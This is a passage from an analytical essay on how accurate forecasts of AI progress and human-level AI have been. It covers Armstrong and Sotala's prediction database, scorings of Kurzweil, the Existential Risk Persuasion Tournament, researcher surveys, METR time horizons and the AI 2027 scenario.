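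The fifteen failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so a list of predictions whose dates had passed by then could contain only failures, even if most of the predictions for later dates were excellent.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) identified a worse problem with the comparison between experts and amateurs. The published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. It had a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, and 62 entries in it read "expert authority". That label apparently covered both experts who relied on intuition and lay people who relied on experts. Experts who gave reasons or built a model were grouped with the amateurs. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert, while the AI theorist Marcus Hutter did not. Armstrong and Sotala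 agreed they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups no longer look alike, since AGI researchers and futurists both expect AI sooner than other AI researchers do. This removes the evidence that experts know no more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they know more. People who think AGI is near are more likely to make a career of it, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody had any insight. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that this kind of self-selection makes a group's median around two decades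 too early. It guesses that the bias from optimists being more likely to state their predictions publicly is less than a decade.

The database is also narrower than its 95 predictions suggest. Muehlhauser examined 65 of its forecasts by individuals and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 (23). The contractors who did the search worked with MIRI, which had close ties to that circle and to the website that ran most of the interviews. They might have found quite different forecasts if they had known more machine-learning researchers.

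### Has AI always been twenty years away?

If forecasters always say AI is twenty years away, their predicted date gets a year later with every year that passes. I. J. Good's date slipped faster than that. In 1962 he expected an intelligence explosion in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Surveys of the field as a whole show a different pattern. Michie's respondents expected a longer wait than Good did, and Grace notes that nearly all later surveys up to 2015 gave medians of thirty to forty years. Since then, the expected wait for HLMI in ESPAI has more than halved. Muehlhauser points out that the contractors who compiled the database found only three public forecasts by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated computing power until it matched the brain's. He thinks the AI boom of the early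 1980s mostly concerned "expert systems", programs that imitated specialists at narrow tasks, rather than human-level machines. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn each other against overselling.

The remaining support for the charge is a cluster in Armstrong and Sotala's data, where roughly a third of predictions fall in one ten-year band around twenty years away. They call this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. AI Impacts agrees that the tendency exists but sees little sign that a bias causes it. One cynical explanation is that researchers choose twenty years because it is close enough to make their work sound important and far enough off that nobody will check during their careers. A more innocent one is that people who expect AI in 150 years seldom publish that prediction.

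A related accusation is that people predict a life-saving technology will arrive just before their own deaths. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years before or after the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each death, about one in six would have fallen in that window by chance, so the strict version of the law has almost no support. A looser version, that people expect to live to see AI, is harder to reject, because anyone under sixty who says "twenty years" will fit it. Minsky, who died in 2016, wrote in 1961, aged 33, that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime".

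### How futurists have done in general

No prediction of when human-level AI will arrive has come true yet, so several people have instead checked futurists' predictions about technologies whose outcomes are already known.

The most famous professional forecast was *The Year 2000* (1967), by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It listed 100 technical innovations as very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and counted it as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay". Muehlhauser (2017) reports that about 45% met this standard. Predictions about business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasting were rated highly, while those about human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives were rated poorly.

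For a 33-year forecast, 45% might be respectable. But Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims, and Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. A scoring rule makes the damage plain. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster stated and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Suppose they gave each item a 90% chance:

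0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Their list contained real information about which technologies were coming, but as a set of probabilities it did worse than answering "50%" to all 100 items, which would have scored 0.25.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil is a better test for AI because he is among its best-known forecasters. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), nine volunteers marked 172 of his statements about 2009 as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. According to a companion post, each volunteer followed a different random order so that those who stopped early would not all skip the same statements. A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, marked him more harshly. Kurzweil had also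 marked himself. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct.

*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* describes how new volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 on the same scale in 2020. Slashdot reported the result in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Who marked | Year predicted | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
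|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 94% | 6% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's predictions did worse over twenty years than over ten, as one would expect. He wrongly forecast, for example, that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays in front of the eyes. Armstrong concluded from the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

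Others have drawn broader, conflicting conclusions. Arb Research, a consultancy, scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave his view in a June 2022 essay titled *The track record of futurists seems … fine*. Dan Luu disagreed with both Arb and Karnofsky in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), arguing that futurists' record is bad overall and that this counts against present-day attempts to predict humanity's problems decades ahead.

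### Why the scores differ so much

Such different verdicts are possible because the marker makes several choices before looking at any facts. Kurzweil's predictions show how much each choice matters.

The score depends partly on how a forecast is divided into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two statements, and one volunteer marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true, giving a score of one out of two. If the sentence had been kept as a single prediction, it would have scored zero out of one.

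Kurzweil's score also depends on whether partly correct predictions count. Markers rated 12% of his statements about 2019 true, 12% weakly true and 10% undecidable. He scores 12% if only "true" counts, 24% if "weakly true" also counts, and 26% if the undecidable statements are then left out. One reader of Armstrong's first small trial required every part of a prediction to be right and gave Kurzweil 10–20%, where Armstrong had given him about half.

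Kurzweil's defenders say that a prediction should count in his favour if the technology arrives two or three years later than he said. That is fair for judging whether he foresaw the technology, but counting late arrivals as successes does not test his timelines.

The percentage of predictions that came true means little unless we know how hard they were. Armstrong thought that even 30% was well above chance, but nobody can say what chance would be for a statement like "unused computes on the Internet are being harvested". It would be better to compare the predictions with what other informed people expected in 1999, but nobody recorded that. The 172 statements are also not independent tests. As a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out, someone could predict computer performance for each of a thousand consecutive minutes, and nearly all the predictions would come true or fail together.

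The strict rules on dates are the right ones for judging AI timelines, and under them the futurists' record looks closer to Luu's verdict than to Karnofsky's. That record is still weak evidence about AI researchers, and weaker evidence about forecasters who state probabilities instead of describing 2019 in a narrative.

### Is the record too thin to judge?

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) examined whether forecasts of ten years or more can be relied on, and reported that past forecasts taught him little about this. Many are too vague to score. For example, one from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. When a forecast is precise, the figures needed to check it may be missing or contradictory. Forecasters hardly ever stated their confidence, so a 50% hit rate could reflect good judgement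 or, as with Kahn and Wiener, gross overconfidence. There is usually no baseline to compare the forecasts against. Few organisers planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to try hard, and when one method did beat another, the studies could seldom show why.

The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose study of political experts used precise questions and stated probabilities. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy fell *toward* chance by less than he had assumed, though people often cite the study as showing that it falls to chance within five years. He also found that the results published in 2005 included only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) has since added longer-range results, but they concern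 slow change in world politics, and Muehlhauser was already unsure how closely Tetlock's questions resembled the ones Open Philanthropy faced.

This is a good reply to sceptics who say that experts have always predicted AI too early, so today's forecasts are too early. They are generalising from a few famous men and ignoring the majority in Michie's poll. But it doesn't answer sceptics who say that nobody has shown they can predict when a technology will arrive decades in advance. Muehlhauser concedes that point, and the burden of proof lies with whoever wants others to rely on a predicted date.

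The two complaints also require different corrections. If past forecasters were biased, a reader should move today's dates later, and AI Impacts' guess of up to two decades is a reasonable starting point for dates volunteered by enthusiasts. If nobody has shown skill, the reader should instead spread the probability over more years, as Armstrong and Sotala recommend. That makes both a very late arrival and an unexpectedly early one more likely than the forecast implies.

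## How accurate have recent forecasts of AI progress been?

Recent forecasts are easier to grade than Simon's or Kurzweil's because many give probabilities for precisely worded events only a few years away. Most of these events are results on benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks, though some of the boldest forecasts about AI in general have overestimated progress.

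The underestimates go back at least to a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, were far above what most forecasters had thought likely. Metaculus users and Steinhardt did best. Superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, were furthest off. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine-learning researchers had improved. Hypermind's design may have contributed partly to the errors. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in*, a review of the contest, recalled that the site had limited how much uncertainty people could express. He also suspected that showing people the current scores had lowered ill-informed forecasts.

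### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 169 participants from June to October 2022. When the institute announced the accuracy results in 2025, it counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

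The tournament had 172 questions, on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and four stages in which participants refined their forecasts and reasons in teams. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations, since they also wanted to know whether people could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

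By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. Four concerned AI benchmarks or competitions: MATH, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the actual results, and the last column shows their ratio.

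| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The ratios are likelihood ratios, and they work like the one in the odds formula for weighing a forecast. For the olympiad:

P(gold, according to experts) / P(gold, according to superforecasters) = 8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7

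If a reader thought in 2022 that the two groups were equally likely to have the more accurate view of AI's near future, the olympiad result should lead them to favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79%.

The experts' forecast was still worse than a plain "50%", which would have earned a Brier score of 0.25. The experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. The experts' figure may also come from very few people. Hadshar notes that the tournament had a small sample of AI specialists, and that only nine of them gave a date for its main question about advanced AI.

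All four results depended heavily on how fast large language models would improve, so anyone who underestimated that in 2022 was likely to be wrong on every question. If the results had been independent, multiplying their ratios would give evidence of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. If any AI able to win olympiad gold was certain to reach the three benchmark scores as well, the chance of all four results would be the chance of gold, and the ratio would stay at 3.7. The real figure lies somewhere between the two, probably much nearer 3.7.

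Forecasters did better when the olympiad was closer. In March 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was 21 November 2025, with a one-in-four chance by 21 June. Only 15 people had answered, and the question required a publicly available model, which the XPT's question did not. Still, these forecasters expected within months a result that the XPT's participants had thought very unlikely less than three years earlier.

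### The other XPT results

The experts' lead disappears when all 38 questions are included. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts answering questions in their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The climate questions help explain this. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but they captured 0.01 million.

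Experts expected more technical progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but their forecasts were more accurate only in AI. The AI experts may have understood language models better, or they may have had the optimism common among people who work on a technology, which happened to be right in AI. Different experts answered the two sets of questions, and the published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

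Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores changed quickly, so the current trend is a more useful starting point for AI forecasts than assuming no change.

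The median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat an algorithm that predicts no change, but no evidence that they beat extrapolating the existing trend.

The Institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The comparison covered risk, not the date of AGI, but it removes an obvious way to choose between experts and superforecasters on long-range questions.

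### Milestones from the researcher surveys

When Grace and colleagues reported the first ESPAI, they expected many of its milestones to come due within a decade and so test AI researchers' forecasts. The 2023 round asked about 39 such tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, even if it chose not to. About 250 people answered for each task.

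Grace and colleagues report at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that passes for a popular musician's new release, and download and retrain a language model without help. Given the best coding systems of late 2026, the first and last of these forecasts look very likely to be right. Checking the second would require an agreed listening test for whether a song is "indistinguishable" from the musician's own work.

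The researchers' later dates look less accurate. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper by 2035, then 12 years away, and to research and write one by 2042, then 19 years away. But in November 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, concluded that progress at Anthropic was already roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. If METR is right, it would be surprising for AI to take another 16 years to research and write a good paper alone, though that is a different task from helping with research.

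In mathematics, the survey's forecasts were 2045 for proving theorems that top journals would publish and 2050 for solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI systems won olympiad gold less than two years after the survey, and their progress in research mathematics since then makes both dates look much too late.

None of this shows how well calibrated the researchers were. If HLMI doesn't arrive by 2027, for example, that will be consistent with the 10% chance they gave it. Only a large set of forecasts can show whether events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time.

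The researchers' revised forecasts are further evidence that progress had surprised them. Of 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. The average date moved one year earlier, and since a year had passed between the surveys, the average expected wait fell by two years.

### LEAP's first results

The XPT's participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. LEAP's panelists began forecasting after its release, but their early forecasts were still too low.

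In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

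Chance could account for a good part of what looks like five years' progress in a few weeks, because the benchmark had only 15 hard problems and each extra solution raises the score by almost seven points. GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had together. A quarter of the superforecasters also expected much more than the median, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

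METR's time horizon is a better test because it covers longer pieces of work. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When LEAP opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

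Mythos thus reached about nine tenths of the experts' forecast with more than seven months of 2026 left. The final result was not yet known in early December, but their forecast could be exactly right only if the record rose by just another tenth of the forecast after May.

The forecast's implied rate of growth may explain the error. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days to the end of December means doubling about every 216 days. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time for METR's tasks at about 210 days, but at only 135 days in 2025. His figures are for the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon needn't grow at the same rate. If it did, the 2025 pace would have given:

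1.5 × 2^(255/135) ≈ 5.6 hours

The median expert's answer was close to the long-run trend and did not reflect the recent acceleration. Extrapolating a trend was more accurate than individual forecasters in the XPT, but the resulting forecast depends on which period of the trend is extrapolated.

Forecasts in a separate study of biological risk were similarly late. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about AI abilities that could make an epidemic more likely. Most of the experts expected AI to reach one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but AI had already crossed it in early 2025.

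### When AI would catch up with forecasters

Forecasters have also predicted when AI would match them at forecasting. By October 2025, the writer Nate Silver had said it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026 suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cup for the first time, and two others finished in the top five.

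In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would outperform the site's ordinary users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The second date has not yet arrived, but AI is already very close to the professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals individually beat every AI.

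Cowen's forecast now looks much better than Silver's, but extending the Metaculus trend in mid-2025 would have favored Silver's. The professionals' lead had grown from 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 to 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and by spring 2026 it was 1.25. The scores are noisy because the questions and contestants change each season, so a trend in four quarterly scores was weak evidence.

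Even the reporting of such forecasts can be disputed. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a LEAP summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about when AI would beat them than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, so its complaint is worth checking against the full report.

### Forecasts that were too early

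People who expect very fast progress have made mistakes in the other direction. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that AI might improve extremely quickly in 2025, perhaps enough to reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. In August, he judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual, with no very large jumps. He had called such rapid improvement plausible, not certain, so the miss counts only mildly against him.

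The AI Futures Project took a larger risk with *AI 2027*, because a detailed scenario can be wrong in many places. The group grades it by comparing events with what the scenario described for the same date, then estimating how fast AI is progressing relative to the scenario. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, it estimated that progress was at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The group calculated that if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach the "automated coder" stage in mid-2027. This is the stage at which the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

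That is a respectable result for a scenario many people thought absurdly fast, but its authors chose the measures and assessed its accuracy themselves. They have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping programmers when the scenario began, so part of the shortfall comes from a wrong starting point. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. In the scenario, China also brings its AI projects together under state control by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this.

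The group changed its verdict in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress. Before METR's report, even the most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

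The new verdict depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the five-month lead could disappear. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

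Other evidence suggests that progress has been slower than forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared *AI 2027* with information that OpenAI and Google had released about how their own staff use AI. He found that the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He used little Anthropic data because the company had not released enough detail.

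Both findings could be right, since they cover different companies and different quantities. AI might speed up research a great deal through short tasks while still failing at long ones. If both are right, *AI 2027* is ahead of schedule on one of its central claims and behind on another, so a single percentage is a poor summary of its accuracy.

Metaculus's forecasts for AGI have also moved later since 2025, when Sarma and colleagues described them as placing AGI about five years away, or around 2030. By late July 2026, the median for the site's "first general AI system", its strong version of AGI, was October 2032. According to Hadshar, the median in October 2022 was 2040 for the strong version and 2028 for the weak version. The strong version had therefore moved about eight years earlier by July 2026, while the weak one, at August 2028, had hardly moved.

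A median forecast can move later even if nothing surprising has happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, as long as AGI hasn't arrived, it has the same chance of arriving each month, and that this gives it an even chance of arriving within five years. After a year without AGI, she will still give it an even chance within five years, so her median date will be a year later. This probably explains part of Metaculus's recent shift. The rest suggests its users had been somewhat too impressed by the progress of 2024 and early 2025, or became too cautious afterwards.

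### From benchmarks to AGI

Forecasters have expected too little of AI on benchmarks, which is some evidence that their AGI dates are too late as well. The underestimates cover school-style exams, programming and biology, and several groups of forecasters made them, some more than once. If these groups share a habit of expecting only modest improvements on current AI, that habit should affect their long-range forecasts too.

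Naam points out that a benchmark needs problems a machine can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that fill most jobs. A forecaster who was badly wrong about the MATH benchmark could therefore still have been right about how long AI would take to run a project with vague aims and uncooperative colleagues.

In the XPT, superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for "advanced AI", against 2046 for the experts. The definition required one system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. These requirements are close to a list of benchmarks, so the superforecasters' failures to predict progress on other benchmarks are a strong reason to think 2060 is too late.

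In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could fully substitute for human labour or change the economy as profoundly. The benchmark results are weaker evidence against this forecast, because such an outcome depends on much more than AI passing tests. The superforecasters were also inconsistent about AGI. During the tournament, they had given a higher probability for a date twenty years earlier, a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The two questions define AGI differently, but a reader who wants to adjust for the superforecasters' past pessimism still has to choose which forecast to start from.

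More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five AI experts answered. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has affirmed it, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't, which is very weak evidence.

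## Does knowing how AI works make someone good at predicting its timing?

By most definitions AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet check who was best at predicting its date. But psychologists have found that whether an expert deserves trust depends as much on the task as on the expert, so one indirect test is how closely predicting AGI's arrival resembles the tasks experts do well.

### Where expert judgement is reliable

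In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions whose judgement researchers had studied. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges generally did well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists did badly. Both lists include highly trained people, and Shanteau traced much of the difference to their tasks. Experts did better when similar cases kept coming up, they soon learned whether they had been right, and the thing they were judging stayed much the same.

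Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view from opposite starting points in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of confident people. They agreed that an expert's intuition is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough for present signs to indicate what will happen later, and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

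Philip Tetlock tested what happens when these conditions are weak. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. The forecasts were only slightly more accurate than chance and less accurate than simple rules such as assuming the current trend would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than well-read people from other fields. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

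AI researchers meet these conditions in much of their daily work, but not when they predict the date of AGI.

| Condition | Tomorrow's weather | Whether an AI experiment will work | The date of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular environment | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Repeated cases | Thousands | Many over a career | None |
| Prompt feedback | Next day | Often days or weeks | None until AGI arrives |

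Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. An AI researcher who is good at judging which experiments will succeed may therefore have no skill at predicting when advances in AI will happen.

The clearest problem is that forecasters lack repeated cases to learn from. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasting to the early days of climate projection and to pandemic preparedness, where the important events are too rare to teach forecasters much. Long experience might partly make up for this, but few researchers have it. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in ESPAI's 2023 round had worked in their area of AI for five years, so at least half of respondents had not worked in their area long enough to make a ten-year forecast and see whether it came true.

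People can also misjudge how AI affected work they have just done. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which METR studied experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers were 19% slower with the tools but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial still shows that people can draw the wrong conclusion from their own experience when they have no measured comparison.

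AI comes closest to meeting the condition of regularity. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal. They give a medium rating to scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, and a low one to specific dates for AGI. A forecaster can therefore predict fairly well how much computing power companies will have in 2030, but not how much AGI requires.

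Technology can also break from its trend. Katja Grace gave two examples in an interview, *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power, equal to about 6,000 years of progress at the previous rate, and high-temperature superconductors brought a jump of about a hundred years. Grace thought researchers might have had a theory that ruled out such superconductors, in which case knowing the field well would have made the discovery harder to foresee.

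### Can a model replace experience?

A forecast that fails these conditions can still have some value. AI Impacts pointed out that experts predict some things very well, including chemical reactions, astronomical events and the existence of the Higgs boson. It concluded that AI has several features of the fields where experts predict badly, though it had not studied that evidence in depth. Overall, it guessed that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but still "potentially fairly informative".

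Kahneman and Klein were also writing about intuition, whereas some forecasters calculate a date. Astronomers can predict an eclipse two hundred years ahead without having practised on it, because the theory they use has passed many other tests. A good enough model of AI progress could also give a reliable date without such practice.

So far, no one has a reliable way to predict when AGI will arrive. The most influential attempt is a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation AGI might need, using the human brain as a guide. It gave a median date of around 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, later analyses using similar models and newer trends gave dates around 2030. They add that estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and that independent researchers have not systematically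 tried to reproduce the influential models.

A model like Cotra's has an advantage over a survey answer because critics can see each assumption and replace it. But if new inputs can move the date by twenty years, the result still depends on somebody's judgement about those inputs. The model's forecast is not comparable to an eclipse prediction, because nobody has tested the link between computing power and AGI.

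### What the people who run the surveys think

Grace is one of the bluntest critics of her own survey's forecasts. After the 2016 round, she reportedly said that talking to experts is one of various ways to estimate AI timelines, and that "we should weight that one down a lot". In the 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, she said that directly asking researchers for the date of high-level AI was "probably pretty uninformative", and that their answers were a small amount of evidence that should not serve as anyone's main guess.

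She gave several reasons besides the inconsistent answers to differently worded questions. Researchers disagreed so widely that most of them had to be wrong. The team had wanted the questionnaire to take about 12 minutes, and she thought it likely that respondents were "barely giving it any thought", though many, more than she had expected, said they had thought about the subject before. They also didn't seem to know how much their field disagreed. Even in 2023, Grace and colleagues report, 44% of those asked said their view of when HLMI would arrive differed "not much" from the typical researcher's, and only 10% said it differed a lot.

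Grace and colleagues are more favourable in their paper on the 2023 survey, where they call researchers "among the best-positioned" to make informed guesses. But they acknowledge that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents.

The two positions are compatible, because researchers can be better placed than most people to predict AI's timing and still not be well placed. The difference in emphasis still matters, because many readers never get beyond the headline date. One critic of the 2017 paper on the first survey objected that its discussion listed reasons to trust the experts, and that someone skimming its abstract could easily miss how inconsistent the answers were. The complaint was fair, and the 2023 paper deals with it better by including a section on why forecasting is hard even for experts.

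Grace didn't expect researchers to know the year AGI would arrive, but she thought they might be able to tell whether it was three years away or fifty. If it were very close, she would expect many more of them to give close dates. Since the first survey, their expected wait for HLMI has more than halved. By Grace's reasoning, this should be some evidence that HLMI is closer, even for a reader who ignores the exact dates. The evidence is weaker if researchers were mainly reacting to the same chatbots that impressed everyone else.

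### What each group knows

AI researchers are not the only candidates. Superforecasters and people who forecast AI full time have different strengths.

| Group | What they know | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | How current systems work and what has already failed | Forecasting practice, and expertise in investment, politics and other outside influences |
| Superforecasters | How to start from past frequencies, state probabilities and revise them | Close knowledge of AI, and evidence that their skill extends over decades |
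| Full-time AI forecasters | Trends in computing, spending and AI abilities, and the main arguments about them | Tested long-range models, and distance from circles that expect AGI soon |

Researchers' knowledge may help less than it seems to, because building AI systems doesn't require a theory of what drives progress across the whole field. Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of various inputs, such as funding, training data or researchers' effort. They received surprisingly many answers of 0% and 100%, meaning that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question. Even the sensible answers varied widely.

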